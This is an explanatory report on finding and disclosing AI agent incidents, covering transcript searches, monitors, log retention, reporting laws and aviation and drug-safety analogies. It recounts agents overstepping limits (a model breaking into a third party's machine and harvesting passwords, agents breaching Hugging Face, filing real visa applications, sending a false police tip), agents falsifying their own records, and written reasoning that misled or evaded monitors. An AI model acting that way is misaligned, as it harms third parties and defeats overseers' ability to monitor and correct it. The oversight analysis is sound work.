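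An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abort the task, but the command did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then found a way onto the internet and into a third party's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more passwords and read one person's private information. The run ended only when it used up its computing budget. A rule that flags departures from normal behaviour might have caught this run even if it did not cover internet access, because trying to quit eight times is presumably unusual.

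Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The transcripts included training runs, records of agents working for other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

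The four incidents consist of seven runs, so the first stage passed on about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs. Most were not errors, since many agents have good reasons to use web addresses, but a person or a system still had to check them. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. If the second stage wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms.

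The wider search found the known incidents again, which is reassuring, although Anthropic designed it with those incidents in mind. Its result applies only to failures that leave signs of internet access. The first stage would have missed an agent that quietly corrupted a company's internal files, and finding one would require a search with a different question.

Complete records also let Anthropic correct its own explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, mainly because Claude had written that it believed the targets were part of a simulation or exercise. For the September assessment, its researchers replayed parts of the transcripts many times from the same point, changing one detail at a time. Opus 4.7's behaviour apparently depended on whether it had permission, rather than on whether the company was real.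 It took action against the real company in about 69% of unchanged replays, and adding a record that showed a business registered years earlier made almost no difference (67%). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were limited to reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

Mythos 5, by contrast, hardly changed its actions when its surroundings were made to look more real, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now believes that the models interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and were reckless in pursuing it. A log with only times and actions would not have allowed these experiments, because a replay requires everything the model had read up to the point being replayed.

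### When the written reasoning misleads

Anthropic also ran some of its monitors on the first three incidents. One was auto mode's approving model, which judges actions without seeing the agent's explanations. Another was an offline monitor, a model that reads transcripts afterwards and checks mainly for sabotage.

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
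|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% without the written reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had written about the harm |

Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the offline monitor treated this as true. The monitor did far better when it couldn't see the reasoning. With the research model, the monitor did better when it could see the reasoning, because the actions looked much like an ordinary exercise and the reasoning revealed the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might catch more than either version alone, but it would also raise more false alarms.

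Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning accidentally affected a penalty for reward hacking. The run was not part of any model Google released. Over the run, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of its answers associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

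Anyone who searched that model's logs for words about cheating would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start of the run and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This evidence comes from only two small runs. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the finding as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

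A company can reward or penalise a model's written reasoning without noticing. Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally done this, and traced the problem to several errors in its training software.

Even without such mistakes, models' written reasoning may become a poorer record. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that more capable base models were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could improve models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models advance. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar trend in the institute's pre-release tests.

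### How long to keep a log

The fourth incident happened in January and Anthropic found it in August. If the company had deleted its transcripts after six months, the last of January's would have disappeared by July 31. Six months happens to be the minimum in the EU's AI Act:

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | The system's lifetime (for the ability to record) |
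| 18 | The provider keeps the technical documentation | Ten years |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls | Six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs it controls | Six months |

A company may therefore have to keep the description of a system twenty times as long as the records of what the system did. Six months is only the minimum for those records. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could expect more. But the article covers only logs under the provider's control, a condition Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* gives in full, so it leaves out providers whose agents run entirely on a customer's computers. The customer then has the main duty under Article 26(6), which BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* lists among its compliance requirements.

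None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on the day Anthropic found its first three incidents, postponed them. The amended *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all four articles. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products. Even then, the six-month rule would probably not cover cases like Anthropic's, because the Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market.

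How long to keep logs depends on how long failures go unnoticed, which nobody knows for unidentified risks. Anthropic's incidents took from a few weeks to about seven months to come to light, but this range is biased towards short delays. A company that deletes its logs after a year will never find in them a failure that took two years to recognise, so a year will always seem long enough from its own experience.

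One inexpensive precaution is to stop deleting any logs as soon as another company reports a new kind of failure. Under a six-month retention limit, stopping deletion on July 21 would have preserved Anthropic's transcripts from the last third of January.

### Privacy

Keeping every log forever would solve the retention problem but create security and legal problems. The refund agent's log contains names, addresses, photographs of people's homes and perhaps details of an illness that explains a late return, and a thief who copied the log would get all of it. European data protection law generally requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and keep it no longer than those purposes need. Old logs are useful because someone may later think of a new question they could help answer, but that is a weak purpose for keeping personal data.

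Article 19 leaves this conflict largely unresolved, since its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law requires something else. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, advises companies to log only what the purposes in Article 12 require and to replace names with codes where possible. That is sensible legal advice for known risks, but a company that follows it strictly may discard the detail necessary for a later search.

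Some of the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy is avoidable. Test runs usually contain little customer data, so a developer can keep their logs for years with little risk to privacy. All of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests. For customer data, the shop can encrypt each person's details with a separate key and chain only the fingerprints of the encrypted text. If a customer asks for deletion, the shop destroys the key, which makes the details unreadable. The encrypted text doesn't change, so it still matches the fingerprints in the chain.

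Companies can also limit what people see when they read the log. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, looks for patterns in how people use Claude without starting from a list of suspected problems. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and analysts look at the groups instead of the conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation had broken the rules.

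This makes bottom-up analysis good at finding harms spread over many ordinary-looking records, such as 60 refunds of $490, but much less suited to finding rare events. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, because a description of a small group could identify someone. The same threshold would probably discard a failure that occurred in seven runs out of 481 million.

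## Which incidents must be reported

Anthropic found seven troubling runs among 481 million transcripts, and other developers know about them because the company chose to publish the results. Incident-reporting laws are meant to make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. But every such law has a reporting threshold, which lawmakers must write before they know what the next failure will look like. A new kind of failure that falls below the threshold may never reach a regulator, even if others could have learned a lot from it.

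These laws are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California adopted one that September.

### California's four clauses

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

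| Clause | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorisation, causing death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| 2 | A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm | The conduct fits, but the damage was too small |
| 3 | Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
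| 4 | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In clause 2, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the second and third, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. A model could escape and destroy $900 million of property without triggering any of the first three clauses, as long as nobody was hurt.

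The definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable", so clause 2, taken literally, would exclude even a billion-dollar disaster that nobody could have foreseen. As with the EU's AI Act, whether a risk counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly officials describe it. A cyberattack by an AI agent, for example, is now plainly foreseeable.

Only clause 4 can apply before anyone has been hurt or any property lost. METR found that the agents falsified some of their own records, which looks like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The increase in catastrophic risk is probably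 the harder condition to meet, since the falsified entries were small experiments that were easy to spot.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the falsified entries. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. It is reasonable to exclude an ordinary password theft on those grounds, but less reasonable to exclude the first publicly known case of hundreds of agents attacking another company on their own initiative.

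Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards, or the agents' use of the German wiki. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom replied that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of its definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The review will therefore consider who must report, but it need not consider which incidents they must report. The legislature would have to change that on its own initiative.

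### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report. But Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that both laws use essentially the same definition as California, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The clause-by-clause analysis of the breach would therefore probably give the same result in all three states.

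A shorter deadline helps only with incidents that fit the definition. OpenAI's investigators connected the breach to their own tests on July 20, and the company told the public the next day. It would have met either a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline, if either had applied. The important delay was between the first warning signs in May and when somebody recognised what they meant.

Deadlines could help more when a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. SB 53 already accounts for this problem by letting a developer file an initial report and amend it later.

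### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The first, in Article 73, requires providers to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). They normally have at most 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so the duty covers few systems for now.

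OpenAI's models fall under the second duty, in Article 55(1)(c). According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The article does not set a deadline in days.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49). An AI system's failure must lead, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of these outcomes:

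- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than California's. One serious injury is enough, whatever the cause, and there is no minimum sum for property damage. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are undefined or vague, which industry has criticised. In Kaplow's terms, California's $1 billion is a rule and the EU's "serious harm" is a standard. The standard is more likely to cover an unfamiliar failure, but it gives a company more room to conclude that its own incident was not serious.

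### Why the next breach may not count

Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach met the EU's definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Writing on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The European Commission's non-binding guidance supports their view that this breach was reportable, because it counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Taking over a company's server and copying its private code is also arguably serious harm to property.

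The second half is plausible for two reasons. The first is that the definition requires harm. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but agents that leave each other notes in a package store have not yet harmed anyone. A regulator that receives reports only after harm occurs will miss the weeks in which a new failure develops.

The second reason is that the Act is mainly about models on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the EU's enforcement, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On that reading, the duty to report may not cover incidents involving only an unreleased model. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases to the public.

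The Hugging Face breach involved both a public model and an unreleased one, so it does not settle the question. If Huxiu's reading is correct, EU rules covered the breach partly because a public model happened to be involved.

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. However, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that the company had filed no formal report about the German wiki or about RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident"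 narrowly. The Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Twenty visa applications

In October, Anthropic reported an incident that probably met none of these definitions. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

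Nobody was hurt and no property was lost, so the states' first three clauses do not apply. The fourth applies only if a model deceived its developer, and this model seems to have been trying to finish its task. It would also be hard to find serious harm under the EU's rules. Yet the incident is informative because it shows that an agent may use a real system when the test system is missing. It also happened during ordinary paperwork, whereas the incidents Anthropic had disclosed over the summer involved hacking exercises.

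Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and contacted the State Department roughly two weeks later, on October 8. By then, the first application had been in a government system for about five months. Another incident in the same disclosure happened in July, when a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September too, and the police complained that detecting and reporting it took about two months. Most of that time passed before detection, and the deadline under SB 53 runs only from discovery.

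### The White House demand and the federal practices

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded on October 9. It told all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and said disclosure was "not optional", in a statement published by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Until then the administration's approach had been voluntary, at least in name. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare attempt to exert more power over AI companies.

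The demand has no harm threshold, so it could cover almost any unfamiliar failure. But it does not define an incident or state a penalty for failing to report one. Although the task force cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, Fischer and Presta found in late November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts. Companies therefore have to guess what counts as an incident, and they can interpret the term narrowly at little legal risk. A few days after the statement, according to Hoefer, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process.

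On October 16, the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a far more precise definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen in development, testing or use, and counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

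This threshold depends on what happened to the operator's control, so an incident can be reportable even if nobody predicted the method and no harm has occurred. The table applies all the thresholds to three events, as if they had been in force at the time.

| Threshold | Messages and forbidden internet access at OpenAI, May | Hugging Face breach, July | Visa applications, May and August |
|---|---|---|---|
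| California, New York and Illinois | No | No, according to California's officials | No |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Disputed | Probably not |
| White House demand | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Federal control incident | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes |

The first column matters most for unidentified risks. Only the federal definition would probably have brought the agents' behaviour to a regulator's attention in late May or June, before OpenAI's own incident responders knew about it. Even under that definition, the internal team that saw the message board would have had to recognise the behaviour as a control incident and pass it on.

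The definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, so it would not cover a case where a fraudster persuades a refund agent to pay false claims. It may also miss harm from agents that stay within their operators' rules, such as the pricing algorithms that colluded at German petrol stations. The NSA's press release describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", which could lead a company to leave out purely internal events, although the full document includes them.

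The practices are also voluntary. Notifying the government is the ninth of ten steps, between coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), the practices are aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, both of which OpenAI's test involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

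SB 53 offers a possible way to make such guidance binding. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of SB 53's own reporting rules, and if it does, failing to meet the federal standards breaks California law. But few developers are likely to choose stricter rules unless they gain something, such as a single set of procedures for several governments.

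### Proposals for a lower threshold

The most developed proposal comes from the think tank GovAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
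4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company that reports from some of the consequences.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first recommendation would change most in California, where the main obstacle to reporting is the amount of harm required. The second would change less there, because SB 53 already covers internal use in principle and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. It would do more in the EU, where it would settle the argument over unreleased models. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which could tell that it was probably facing an AI agent but not whose agent it was.

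Independent investigation would address the weakness of the METR inquiry, which was that OpenAI had to agree to its scope. An investigator with legal powers could ask why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. But "sufficiently serious" is another threshold, and somebody has to apply it to events that nobody yet understands. A few agents asking each other for missing files in May would hardly have looked serious enough for an outside inquiry.

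Mission Local reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 strengthened, although its leaders opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's change of position is some evidence that the present reporting threshold is too high, since a lower one would require the company to report more. But a lower threshold would also benefit OpenAI, because it has already disclosed its worst known incident, while competitors may not have disclosed theirs.

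*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A definition that no publicly known incident has clearly met is poorly suited to providing that information.

### Too many reports

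A low threshold could produce more reports than anyone can read. Anthropic's search found 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. If a broad definition of a near miss covered only one in 10,000 of them, a single company would have to file about 920 reports. Fear of penalties would increase the number, because a company unsure whether an event counts would find it safer to report it.

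A compromise would be to require developers to report serious incidents within days and near misses in batches. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The legislature could require these summaries to list control near misses too, grouped by type. One entry would then cover all 1,200 agents on OpenAI's second message board.

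Grouping can hide unfamiliar failures, however. A company groups events by what it thinks they have in common, so it might have filed the agents' messages under "unusual package store traffic". Similarly, the federal practices call for companies to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance, but an event may score low only because nobody understands it. It would be safer to report unexplained events separately, whatever their apparent severity.

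### Secrecy

In California, the people who could learn most from an incident report may never see it, because the state exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports through the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The state may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not require anyone to tell the victim or other developers. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised yearly summary that leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity.

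Some of this secrecy is justified. A full report on the breach, filed in early July, might have described a software flaw that JFrog had not yet fixed. Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to be frank. But a regulator could withhold details of the flaw and still publish what the agents did. For example, it could report that agents in separate test runs communicated through a shared package store. Other developers would then know what to look for, and the report would give an attacker very little. A yearly summary would be too slow, since OpenAI's agents went from their first messages to the breach in about two months.

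The EU's regime has a similar weakness. GovAI points out that the regime doesn't require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents across the industry.

### The incentive not to look

A company that reports candidly may also suffer for it. Hoefer observes that a good report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. After Anthropic disclosed the visa form incidents, the task force publicly described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". A competitor that had never searched its records had nothing to report and was not rebuked.

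Existing law does little to correct this. SB 53 fines large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no fine. Neither group can miss the 15-day reporting deadline for an incident it has not discovered. Higher fines alone could even discourage companies from searching for incidents, by making discovery more expensive.

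Safe harbours reduce the legal risk of reporting. The European Commission has taken a small step in this direction by stating, according to act legal, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A stronger safe harbour might stop regulators from basing a fine on a report that was filed promptly. If it also shielded companies from victims' claims, a careless developer could escape liability by filing a report. Protecting only the report itself, and not the underlying facts or the duty to pay for damage, would avoid most of that problem.

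This still gives a company little reason to search. GovAI's recommendation on preserving data helps because it keeps the evidence available to anyone willing to look. Lawmakers could go further and start the reporting deadline when a competent developer would have discovered the incident, rather than when the developer actually did. This standard would work fairly well for forbidden internet access, which Anthropic has shown a company can find in a day or two. But if nobody has described a type of failure, a court can't point to an accepted search that the developer should have carried out.

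## What incident reports can reveal about unknown failures

A new type of failure often first appears in a report of one odd event. For the hazard to be recognised, someone has to collect and classify the report, compare it with others, investigate the cause and warn whoever could be hurt next. Aviation and medicine have decades of practice at this. Aviation analysts can learn a lot from the details of a single event, while drug regulators rely more on counting reports. The aviation approach seems easier to transfer to AI.

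### Two flights into Dulles

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died, according to the official accident report, the NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975). (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

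Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that the pilots reported the ambiguous approach chart to a new internal programme. United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. But there was no established way to warn other airlines quickly, and the report did not help the next crew.

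The crash led the FAA to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an inadvertent violation if they report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and it is a narrow version of the safe harbours that GovAI wants lawmakers to try for AI companies.

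Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event, code the important ones by standard categories, and sometimes phone the person who wrote in. The phone call is probably the most useful step for an unfamiliar failure, because a form covers only what its designers thought of. The analysts then remove anything that could identify the reporter. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that can fix it, since NASA cannot order a repair itself.

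One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a radio beacon called Gipper. An FAA office looked into it and found that a chart for pilots and the chart for controllers gave different directions for the pattern. A pilot and a controller could each have followed their own chart and expected the aircraft to be in different places. The alert exposed this hazard without anyone being hurt, and the office expected to correct the charts by October 5.

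By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", so the evidence that the system works consists mainly of corrected charts and similar repairs. This evidence is weaker than a measured fall in deaths but still quite persuasive.

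### 15,214 close encounters

Collecting reports is not enough if nobody compares them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined the airport's 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024. KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reports that the agency found 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close. In 85 of these, or about two a month, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

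The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that the FAA had largely reviewed the encounters one at a time and asked whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter in which everyone followed the rules would presumably have seemed to need no action, much like a single refund of $490. Staff also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad.

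The risk of this collision was already partly known. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* notes that local controllers had made recommendations about the danger and that the FAA had not acted on them. But the case still suggests that a database of AI incidents won't reveal hazards by itself, because the FAA had the reports and a great deal of experience in using them.

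### Thirty reports in a thousand

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. They have too many to investigate each in depth, so they look for combinations of product and effect that are reported more often than expected. This is called disproportionality analysis, and a common version uses a simple table. The figures here are made up.

| | Reports that mention the effect | Reports that do not | Total |
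|---|---|---|---|
| The product | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

For the product, the odds that a report mentions the effect are 30/970, or about 0.031. For all other products, they are 500/99,500, or about 0.005. Dividing one by the other gives the reporting odds ratio:

(30/970) / (500/99,500) ≈ 6.2

If the product were like the others, about five of its reports would mention the effect, not 30. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of actual to expected reports runs from about 4.2 to 8.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

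Every number in the table counts reports, and nobody knows how many people took each product, so the calculation doesn't show that people who take the product are six times as likely to suffer the effect. Suppose another 9,000 people report that the product gave them a mild rash. The 30 serious cases remain, but the ratio falls to (30/9,970)/(500/99,500), or about 0.6, and the signal disappears. News coverage can raise the ratio by prompting people to report one effect of one product. The ratio can also be high because the disease that a drug treats causes the effect.

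*Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, a study of one rare disorder, lists many of these biases and states that such ratios cannot establish causes, rates or absolute risk. Researchers often ignore these limits. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) warn in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that misreading the ratios causes unjustified alarm and buries true signals in noise.

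The ratios can still be informative. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and effects in which the results of disproportionality analysis correlated with the risks measured in observational studies. But the researchers had chosen pairs for which regulators already had good evidence, so the comparison provides little evidence about how often a surprising new signal turns out to be real.

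Sometimes a few reports are enough to start an investigation. In August 2010, Sweden's medicines agency announced that doctors had reported several cases of narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep, in young people who had received the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. Nobody had been watching for narcolepsy as a side effect. Researchers in Finland then compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people aged 4 to 19. They found that narcolepsy was about 13 times as common among the vaccinated, or roughly one extra case per 16,000 vaccinated people. In 2011, the European Medicines Agency recommended restricting the vaccine's use in people under 20.

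The doctors' reports raised the question, but only the Finnish comparison provided a way to estimate the risk, because it included people who were well. It also helped that narcolepsy already had a name. Drug monitoring is good at finding new links between known products and known effects. It would have been less effective if no doctor could have named the effect, and the risks from AI agents may be closer to that case.

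### How many cases go unreported

Doctors report only a small share of the side effects they see. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared reports with the cases detected. In the median study, 94% of cases went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

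If 94% of cases go unreported, the 30 reports in the example represent about 500 cases. They would represent about 170 if 82% went unreported, and 1,500 if 98% did. The odds ratio would still be right if every combination of product and effect went unreported to the same extent, but people are probably more likely to report a dramatic effect of a new drug than a familiar effect of an old one.

Even extremely severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes, over six years, of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of the episodes, or about 27, reached the national monitoring programme. In an Australian hospital, staff had reported about 72% of 81 severe skin reactions. The gap suggests that reporting depends heavily on local habits, which an institution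 can change.

Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents, because measuring under-reporting requires a second, more complete count of incidents. There are signs that under-reporting is substantial. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that after the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI employee told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while" internally.

### What databases of AI incidents contain

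Several groups now collect AI incidents, but the largest public databases depend heavily on the news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined three of these databases and obtained 9,705 articles about incidents, fewer than the number of reports aviation's system receives in a typical month. The articles mainly describe failures that a journalist noticed and thought worth writing about, so such a database would be unlikely to contain a note in a package store asking for a missing file.

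*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest thing to a dedicated collection of agent incidents, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers, who work for a company that sells security products for agents, searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. For each record, they coded how the event became public, whether the agent itself acted, and whether anyone suffered real harm.

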